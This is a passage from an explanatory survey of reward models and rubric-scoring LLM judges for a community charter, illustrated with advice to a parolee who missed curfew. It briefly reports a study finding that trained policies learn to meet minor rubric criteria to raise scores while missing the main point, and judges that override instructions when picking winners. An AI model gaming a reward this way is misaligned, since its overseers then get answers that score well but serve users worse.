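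The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. In SkyworkAI's *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a usage guide for a family of open reward models, the correct answer to an arithmetic problem about sharing apples scores 23.0 and a wrong one scores 3.6. When Yin and colleagues mixed scores from this family with a verifier's rewards, they had to divide the scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer.

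### Open reward models to start from

Yin and colleagues' main results rely on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, a set of eight models made at the Chinese company Skywork AI. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Annotators with search engines and other tools verified a small share. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled ones as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. On release in July 2025, the best 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks, ahead of some with 70 billion parameters.

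Smaller reward models may be enough for a community. When Yin and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter reward model with versions of 3 and 4 billion, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to about 54, still well above any score obtained with the verifier. On Arena-Hard, another conversational test, the smaller reward models led to slightly better results.

It is less clear whether anyone outside the company can inspect the 26 million pairs. Readers asked for them on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and no reply had appeared there as of May 2026, although *ReflectRM* (2026) reports training on "the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset". The 80,000 pairs used for the previous generation are public. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from that set because they overlapped with the prompts of a popular benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November, still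 uses the set.

| Reward models | Maker | Parameters | Training data | Terms and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork AI | 0.6 to 8 billion | 26 million pairs | Weights public, under Apache 2.0 if built on Qwen3 and Llama licences otherwise |
| Tulu 3 reward model | Ai2 | 8 billion | Public, synthetic and human-made sets | Weights public, part of an open post-training suite |
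| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | 70 billion | NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preferences | Llama licence, commercial use allowed |
| Flexible Principles | NVIDIA | 32 and 70 billion | 33,000 judgements on principles | Weights, data and recipe public |
| InternLM2-Reward | InternLM team | 1.8 to 20 billion | 2.4 million pairs | Weights public, data closed |

Ai2 also published reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues advise choosing a reward model from the same lineage as the policy, because they saw large drops in performance when the two differed. That would matter to a group training Olmo 3, since Ai2 built these reward models on Llama. But a mismatch doesn't always hurt performance. Yin and colleagues' Qwen3 policy did about as well with the 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model as with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 one. *Reward Models Inherit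 Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that the base model also matters for values, because reward models inherit some of its biases.

Trying several open reward models provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Reward models that reason first

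Much of the newer work concerns reward models that write an assessment before scoring. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, reads a conversation and two answers, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trains such a model with GRPO, starting from a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. The human labels serve as answers to check verdicts against, and a verdict that agrees with them earns more reward.

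A reward model that compares answers needs another answer to compare each one with. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares the policy's answers with each other, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) compares them all with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to publish the family's weights, software and recipes, plus any data it has the right to redistribute. A group that wants to use a particular reward model would need to check that the release includes it.

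*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models that reason before scoring take more than 10 seconds per task, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for a model that outputs a score directly. One of Yin and colleagues' runs scored about 61,000 answers and used 20 to 27 GPU-hours in total. Scoring that many answers one at a time, at 10 seconds each, would take 170 hours. Scoring many at once would cut the time, but the reward model could still use more compute than the rest of the training.

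The extra time spent reasoning doesn't always produce a better reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used 4-billion-parameter models both as policies and as reward models, and rated the policies on a separate Elo scale, where higher is better. With a reward model that was trained on preferences and answered directly, the policy peaked at 961. With a trained reward model that reasoned first, the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained reasoning model, the policy scored 542 at the same step. Preference training raised the policy's peak with the direct model from 476 to 961, but the benefit for the reasoning model didn't last.

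### Principles as an input

An ordinary reward model has its idea of a good answer fixed in its weights. Wang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, trained theirs to read a principle along with the prompt and the answer, and to predict whether the answer fulfils it. The reward is

$$r=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the reward is 2.2. A reward of zero means the model is undecided, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the reward can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's. A 70-billion-parameter version answers immediately, and a 32-billion-parameter version reasons before answering.

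The training data came from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public set of 40,821 samples with paragraphs of criticism by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model extracted 1.2 million principles from these paragraphs, each with a judgement on whether the answer fulfilled it, and had to quote the passage that supported each one. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one, which left about 33,000 judgements. A looser threshold for similarity left 95,000 and a stricter one 11,000, and both produced slightly worse reward models.

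The reasoning version worked well as a reward: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained with it rose from 44.0 to 55.6 on a newer version of Arena-Hard, against 47.5 with a Bradley–Terry model. This design would appeal to a community because it can change the reward by rewriting a sentence. But the training principles are qualities like "clarity" and "accuracy of information", and more than half are a single word. The test of whether the model follows principles covered seven similar qualities, such as relevance and lack of repetition. It did not show whether the model could reliably score a principle like "puts legal counsel before contact with the parole officer", which remains untested. The agreement filter also works against such principles. If only one of three annotators has been to prison, and only that annotator objects to an answer that sends the user to his parole officer, the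 filter deletes the objection.

A reward has to combine a charter's many principles. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* scores both answers on each principle and then gives an overall verdict, and only the verdict is used as the reward. NVIDIA could change the principles between rounds of training without retraining the reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* averages the separate scores instead. The reward model determines how much each principle counts toward an overall verdict, whereas an average has visible weights. But equal weights can hide a low score on one principle. An answer that scores 5 for warmth, 5 for clarity and 1 for legal caution still averages 3.7.

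### How 60 per cent becomes every time

Suppose 100 members of Second Life Project compare two more answers about the missed curfew. Answer A tells the man to wait until a lawyer has advised him. Answer B tells him to try a lawyer, but to report the breach within 24 hours whatever happens. Sixty members prefer A and 40 prefer B. If the reward model trains on all 100 labels, its loss is lowest when its prediction matches the vote:

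$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A-r_B=\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

The reward model's scores still reflect the disagreement, because the gap between A and B is small. But A scores higher, so a policy that maximises the reward gives A every time, and the 40 members who thought the deadline mattered more never get the answer they preferred.

A KL penalty reduces this effect. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If A and B start out equally likely and are the only options, the policy gives A 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 98% when it is 0.1, and always when there is no penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts the penalty. In a group of two As and two Bs, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether A's reward exceeds B's by 0.41 or 20.

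The disagreement often disappears even earlier. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference datasets typically reduce several people's votes to one majority label. The data then show only that A is better, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens, so training treats a 60–40 split like a unanimous vote.

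Skywork's filtering has a similar effect because it discards pairs whose labels conflict with its models' judgement. In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues put the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed, and the benchmark scores rose. Many of the original labels were probably mistakes, but a filter like this can't distinguish a mistake from a minority preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed pairs may include unrepresentative judgements and that any single reward model may favour some kinds of answer.

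### Several rewards instead of one

One alternative is to sort labellers into clusters, as Polis does with voters, and train a reward model for each. This requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from every cluster. Halpern and colleagues object that preferences depend on context, so people who agree about curfews may disagree about religion. They add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Demographic clusters may capture little, since the choice of raters made only a small difference to the models in Ali and colleagues' experiments.

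MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a policy to raise the lowest of the clusters' rewards. Suppose the members consider a third answer, C, which explains the deadline and gives the number of a weekend legal helpline.

| Answer | Reward, cluster of 60 | Reward, cluster of 40 | Average per member | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for a lawyer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
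| B: report within 24 hours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C: deadline and helpline | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Maximising the average gives A, while the max-min rule gives C, which nobody ranks first but everybody finds acceptable. The rule ignores the size of a cluster, so it would protect four people as strongly as 40. It also needs scores that are comparable between clusters, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 10 to every score from the cluster of 40 would leave that cluster's predicted preferences unchanged, but the cluster of 60 would then always count as worst off. The policy would therefore go back to A.

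Halpern and colleagues avoid clusters altogether. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, so that the weighted share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. They call this *pairwise calibration*. If $p^\star$ is the true share of people who prefer $y_1$ and $\hat p$ the weighted share of reward models that do, the set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated when

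$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^\star)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

For the curfew pair, a single reward model that always picks A has an error of $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. Adding a second model that always picks B, and weighting the two 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error to zero. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard in general, but that a set whose size grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ can always reach an error of $\varepsilon$.

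Their practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, and adjusts the weights after each addition. They tested it on four public datasets, with reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labels per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |
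| PersonalLLM (scores from models, not people) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |

On all four, two to four reward models together had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that picks a winner could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The comparison favours using several models a little, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split through the gap between its scores for the two answers. The main advantage should come when each reward model trains its own policy, so that the minority view survives maximisation. Halpern and colleagues did not train those policies. As a substitute, they had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed between models.

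A chatbot with several policies could show all their answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. If it picked at random for the curfew question, it would tell four men in ten to report and the other six to wait. Showing both answers, with the reasons for each, seems a better way to respect a disagreement about legal risk. Halpern and colleagues themselves doubt that calibration suits every contested or sensitive question.

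The method works without records of who gave which label, which protects privacy. But many different combinations of people can produce the same vote shares, so the reward models need not correspond to real factions, and a community can't use them to tell whether the same 40 members lose every time. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree too much with the population. On data as divided as MultiPref, their bound on the resulting error is too loose to be reassuring, and a removed model could be the only one that represented a small minority.

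### What a group has to supply

A group needs prompts, at least two answers to each, and labels. The amounts in published work vary widely with the aim.

| Aim | Data used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model with 8 billion parameters, better than the best earlier open one with 70 billion | About 290,000 curated pairs | Liu and colleagues |
| Reward model that takes principles | 33,000 judgements, from 40,821 samples | Wang and colleagues |
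| Reward model that reasons first | 20,000 comparisons for imitation and 5,000 for reinforcement learning | *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* |
| Calibrated set of reward models | 3,217 to 263,256 pairs, with 3.5 to 10 labels each | Halpern and colleagues |

Careful labelling can matter more than volume. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement. Checking the labels with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, the reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and by 3.2 when they followed a full protocol with search engines and other tools. A community could use its charter to write such notes for annotators.

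One hundred members who each label 100 pairs produce 10,000 labels, enough for 2,500 pairs with four labels each. At two minutes a label, each member would spend a little over three hours. Every study in the table used more than 2,500 pairs, but those studies built reward models from general language models. Adapting a finished reward model to one community's charter might take far fewer pairs, though none of the studies measured this.

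Four labels give only a rough estimate of a divided vote. If the true split is 60–40, sampling alone produces an average squared error of 0.24/4, or 0.06, which is over a third of the 0.16 that a calibrated set is meant to remove. A group that wants to preserve disagreement should therefore collect more labels on contested questions, even if it covers fewer of them. It should also let members record a tie. In *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of the labels in the length-filtered MultiPref data are ties, which the training ignores, although it is useful to know that some people have no preference when others have a strong one.

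A reward model that takes principles can start with just the charter's wording and no new pairs. The group would still need labelled pairs to check whether the scores match its members' judgement. Wang and colleagues' test of principle-following used 487 pairs, each with one answer that fulfilled the principle and one that didn't, and kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. A community could label a test of that size in a few evenings.

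## Language models as judges, scoring against written criteria

A general-purpose language model can also score answers against a charter without first training a reward model. The idea goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles. In the first stage, the model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote each answer several times, using a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. Those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

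Bai and colleagues wanted principles that people could read and that developers could change without collecting new human labels. They had chosen their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo them.

Constitutional AI uses its principles to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers during training. Many later systems omit the reward model and have a judge score the answers directly.

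### Three ways to get a number from a judge

In holistic scoring, the judge gives each answer one overall grade, usually from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Olmo 3's judge works this way. The method needs only one call to the judge per answer, but a grade of 7 for advice about a missed curfew doesn't show whether mentioning a lawyer affected the grade.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. GRPO needs a number for every answer, and comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer with one chosen at random from the group, which takes 15. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so some systems run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the two results.

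In rubric scoring, the judge checks the answer against a list of weighted criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They phrase faults as things to avoid, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. A criterion that a community writes down with a weight of −2 therefore enters the formula with a weight of 2.

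For the man who missed his curfew, Second Life Project's principle about legal counsel might become these three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to contact a lawyer or legal aid clinic before the parole officer | 5 |
| Tells the user to check whether his conditions set a deadline for reporting | 3 |
| Suggests talking it over with a therapist employed by the parole department | −2 |

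Take the answer "Get the legal aid clinic on the phone before you speak to your parole officer." It meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third:

$$r=\frac{5\cdot 1+3\cdot 0+2\cdot 1}{5+3+2}=0.7$$

Another convention is to subtract 2 points for the fault and divide by the positive weights alone, which would give the answer 5/8, or 0.625. Within one prompt, both conventions produce the same GRPO advantages, because these don't depend on the offset or scale of the scores. A veto, in which a confirmed fault cancels the credit for everything else, does change the ranking. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses one to train models that answer questions about images. If members consider the therapist suggestion dangerous, a veto is more appropriate than a weight of −2.

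The choice of weights can decide which answer wins. In the next table, each column changes one weight from the column before.

| Answer | 5, 3, −2 | 5, 3, −4 | 2, 3, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring legal aid before your parole officer. | 0.70 | **0.75** | 0.67 |
| Check your conditions for a deadline and ring your parole officer today. | 0.50 | 0.58 | **0.78** |
| Ring a lawyer first, check for a deadline, and talk to the parole department's therapist. | **0.80** | 0.67 | 0.56 |

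Each of the three answers scores highest in one column. A fourth answer that recommends the lawyer, mentions the deadline and leaves out the therapist would score 1 in every column, so the weights matter only until the policy produces an answer that meets every criterion. Until then, an answer that misses the main point can make up the lost score by meeting minor criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training leads policies to produce such answers.

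### Who writes the criteria

A charter applies to every conversation, but these criteria make sense only for questions like the one about the curfew. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a constitution as a general expectation about which criteria matter, and a rubric as that expectation applied to a particular prompt. The criterion about legal counsel, for example, doesn't apply to a question about cooking rice. Someone has to turn the general expectation into a specific rubric for every training prompt.

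Experts can write the criteria by hand, as clinicians did for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria. For *RubricBench* (2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items per prompt, each with one requirement, before seeing any answers, so that they could not tailor the rubric to an answer they liked. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) adds that subjective words need an anchor, such as an example, a threshold or a decision rule. For example, "is respectful" could be replaced with "does not call the user an offender", which a judge can check without guessing. At ten minutes per rubric, 3,000 prompts would take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 members.

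A model can write rubrics much faster than people can, but those rubrics may make its judgments less accurate than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in difficult pairs from JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 55.6% with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. When it also saw sample answers while writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

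Their own method, *recursive rubric decomposition*, starts from such a rubric and eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to tell good answers apart, so the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then remove criteria that repeat others or reward worse answers, and the cycle repeats until the model proposes few new criteria. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20. The software then lowers the weight of criteria that tend to be met together. Without this step, a rubric with separate items for naming a lawyer, naming a clinic and giving a clinic's number could count legal help three times. The method reached 73.3% accuracy.

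Second Life Project would worry about the filter meant to remove criteria that reward worse answers. The filter discards any criterion that favours an answer from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gives the standard advice that the members distrust and the weaker model recommends a lawyer, the filter discards the criterion that rewards recommending a lawyer.

A model can also read the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair and write criteria that explain the choice. The OpenRubrics dataset contains criteria written this way. Members would then only have to label pairs, but a label gives no reason, so the rubric may reward brevity when members preferred the answer because it recommended a lawyer.

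### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it. The system, Rubric-ARM, uses two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, then picks the better answer. Both models receive a reward when the pick matches the human or AI label in the data. GRPO trains them in alternation, starting with the judge and keeping one model fixed while it updates the other.

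Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on a set of reward-model benchmarks. An earlier system that learned to write criteria and judge by them only through imitation averaged 70.1, and an untrained Qwen3 model doing both jobs averaged 58.9. Training the writer before the judge in each cycle lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy signal. When Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy's average on instruction-following and conversation tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using a reward model that reasons at length. Rubric-ARM is also fast for a system that writes out its reasons. It took 33.5 seconds to make 100 comparisons, while one of those reasoning models took 260.

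Members could read the rubrics that such a system writes and object to them. But training rewards any rubric that leads the judge to the right label, so it doesn't correct criteria that predict the members' choices for the wrong reasons.

### What rubrics have achieved as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested rubric-based rewards in GRPO training. Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, each with a reference answer, and used OpenAI models to turn the reference answers into rubrics averaging about 7.5 criteria. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In a separate comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which have rubrics written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric rewards in the table come from a judge that was given the whole rubric and produced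 one grade.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model worked as well as rubrics written by doctors when the model had a good answer to work from. A community could do something similar by having members write exemplary answers and a language model extract criteria from them. In the main experiments, a single generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which is a reason not to give the judge only a charter. However, HealthBench also grades against rubrics, so the test resembles the training and may overstate how well the method works.

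Gunjal and colleagues tried both using the formula to add up separate verdicts and having the judge assign one grade from the whole rubric, with criteria labelled "essential", "optional" and so on. The single grade worked best overall. In another test, removing the importance labels didn't lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), perhaps because good medical answers tend to meet most criteria at once. In the curfew example, by contrast, the weights determined the result. A group that cares about such trade-offs has reason to prefer the formula because its weights are visible, even if it performs slightly worse.

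*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the model-written approach to about 110,000 prompts. Several models draft criteria from the prompt and a reference answer, and a second step merges the drafts. A final step compares two excellent answers and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from good ones. Rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria. Programs check the objective criteria, such as word counts, and a judge model checks the rest.

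Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, first by having it imitate the highest-scoring answers, then by reinforcement learning. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025. Much of the gain came from the rubrics. On the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, replacing the original rubrics with new ones from this process raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1. The judge's size mattered less; with reinforcement learning alone, replacing a 120-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 66.2 to 60.3.

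### Open Rubric System

Jia and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, combine rubrics with pairwise comparison. They write no rubrics in advance. A fixed document, the *meta-rubric*, tells the judge how to write criteria, which ones to prioritise and which failures to treat as unacceptable. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the differences, writes weighted criteria about them, and gives each criterion a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The software then computes

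$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first answer is much better on legal counsel (weight 5) and slightly worse on the deadline (weight 3), the score is (10 − 3)/8, or about 0.88. When a program can check a requirement, such as a word limit, its result adds to or subtracts from the reward.

Open Rubric System averaged 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks. The best open reward model that outputs a single score, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.3. The comparison is uneven because the judge has 235 billion parameters and the reward model has 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the system averaged 82.6, above the Skywork model built on the same base (77.6) but below the best Skywork model. Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs lowered the large judge's average to 86.1.

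Jia and colleagues needed preference data even though they did not train the judge. An automated search repeatedly edited the meta-rubric and kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The resulting meta-rubric scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, against 85.4 for the experts' first draft. For special domains, people review the errors and revise the meta-rubric by hand. A community could do the same with its own pairs.

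They also trained a policy with the system in place of a reward model. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3, although the score on one, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by a point. The judge ran on 128 data-centre processors, and scoring took 45% of each training step, more than generating the answers did. Another drawback for a group with a charter is that the judge chooses new criteria and weights for every pair. If members have agreed to give legal counsel a weight of 5, they would have to fix that number in the meta-rubric.

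### Judges and reward models compared

| | Reward model with a single score | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What members can inspect | A number, and the training pairs if published | The criteria, the weights and each verdict |
| How to revise it | Relabel pairs and retrain | Edit the text |
| Data needed | Thousands to millions of pairs | None to start, some pairs to test it |
| Computation per answer | One quick pass | At least one written judgement, up to one per criterion |

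The method in the last row can require many judgements. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* setting, a judge that checks each criterion separately makes 120 judgements per prompt (16 answers times 7.5 criteria). The three curfew criteria would need 48, and a RubricHub rubric with 30 criteria would need 480. Asking about all the criteria in one call reduces this to 16 longer judgements. For a community with a few thousand prompts and a small judge, that may be less of a burden than having members label enough pairs for a reward model.

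A judge can fail to apply criteria even when they are easy to read. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a case in which an essential criterion required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer concluded that overriding it could be justified, yet two judges using the same rubric gave it very different ratings. Across four training runs, the software set aside about a quarter of 25,600 answers because of such disagreements. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, was the more lenient one in 99.6% of those disagreements.

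Written criteria are easy to edit, but the policy has to train again before an edit affects its answers, and a small change of wording can shift scores unintentionally. To detect criteria whose meaning drifts during training, Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of answers at two points in time and subtracting the correlation between the two sets of scores from 1. They have not tested this, but a community could use the same calculation before adopting an edit, by scoring a hundred answers under the old and new wording and reading those whose scores changed most.

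### When the criterion itself is in dispute

Most published rubrics concern subjects where experts largely agree on what a good answer contains. Medicine and science each make up 27.1% of RubricHub, instruction following 20.9% and writing 15.9%, which leaves about 9% for general chat. In the medical set from *Rubrics as Rewards*, 377 of 20,166 prompts concern ethics. Some rubrics do cover values, such as those derived from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, but a community that wants to reward values will find little to reuse. It will also lack the reference answers that the medical rubrics relied on heavily.

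Members who accept all three curfew criteria may still disagree about their weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under another, though both weightings are consistent with the rubric. They propose declaring an answer the winner only if it wins under every weighting the group accepts. Suppose Second Life Project's members agree that legal counsel counts for more than the deadline, but not on how bad it is to suggest the therapist. The answer that recommends only legal aid then beats the one that sends the man straight to his parole officer, whatever the exact weights. But there is no clear winner between the legal-aid answer and the one that covers lawyer, deadline and therapist, because the result depends on whether the penalty for suggesting the therapist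 outweighs the credit for covering the deadline.

When each answer wins on some criteria, judges tend to pick a winner without mentioning the conflict. Pan and colleagues told six open models which answer had won on each criterion and instructed them to report conflicts as undetermined. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models handled every clear case correctly but still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model kept its choice after the answers swapped places, it had picked the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions banned deciding that way. Models that reasoned first broke the instructions only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, was given the answers themselves and a rubric without trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating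 its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

People also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that annotators applying the same rubric differed over whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative". Pan and colleagues measured the effect of such disagreement using raters who had scored answers on several criteria and picked an overall favourite. They compared pairs where one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, so the weights given to the criteria could not change the result. The result contradicted a rater's favourite in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average of other raters' scores. A language model judge's scores may also differ from those of community members,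 so members should mark a sample of answers on each criterion and compare their marks with the judge's, as well as approving the wording of the criteria.

Writing down the criteria can resolve some disputes. Members who care most about lawyers and members who care most about deadlines can each add a criterion, since one answer can satisfy both. A rubric can also contain a condition, such as "if a deadline will pass before a lawyer can reply, tells the user to report in time". If members reject that compromise, each side could write its own rubric, and training could raise the lower of the two scores, as in the max-min rule. Rubric scores suit that rule better than Bradley–Terry scores do because they all run from 0 to 1. But a side that writes a very demanding rubric will usually have the lower score, and training will then use only that side's criteria, so the two sides would first have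 to agree on how strict each rubric may be.

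## Biases that reward models and judges bring with them

Even when members agree on every criterion and weight, scores can still reflect the biases of the model that applies the criteria. Some biases concern the form of an answer, such as its length, layout or place in a comparison. Researchers can measure these by changing the form and keeping the content the same. Biases towards particular values are harder to measure, because people disagree about what an unbiased score would be.

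### Position, length and layout

A judge with *position bias* favours an answer because of where it appears in the comparison. *Length bias* favours longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, and *style bias* favours a certain layout or tone. Sadman Kabir Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares only its title with the study of the bone marrow criterion, measured all three in five judges, using pairs of answers that deserve a tie. In the position test, both answers are identical. In the length test, one answer is a padded copy of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In the style test, the same content appears once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is

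$$b=P(\text{prefers the suspected favourite})-P(\text{prefers the other answer})$$

If a judge picks the padded answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the original in 10 and neither in 10, its length bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
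| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Position bias was at most 0.04, although earlier studies had found it to be serious. Claude had a reversed length bias of −0.12, favouring the short answer over the padded one, but on 50 pairs that is a difference of only six verdicts. When one answer was complete and the other cut short, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred markdown much more strongly than people did, choosing the markdown version in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two human annotators chose it in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs.

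These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their differences give a group good reason to test the judge it plans to use. Fifty pairs would be enough to reveal a bias as large as most in the table.

Soumik also tested remedies by counting how often each judge agreed with human labels on two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which contains ordinary conversations, and LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal. One remedy, swapping, runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. The combined remedy adds step-by-step reasoning and a five-part rubric to swapping.

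| Judge | MT-Bench, no remedy | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, no remedy | LLMBar, swapped | LLMBar, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
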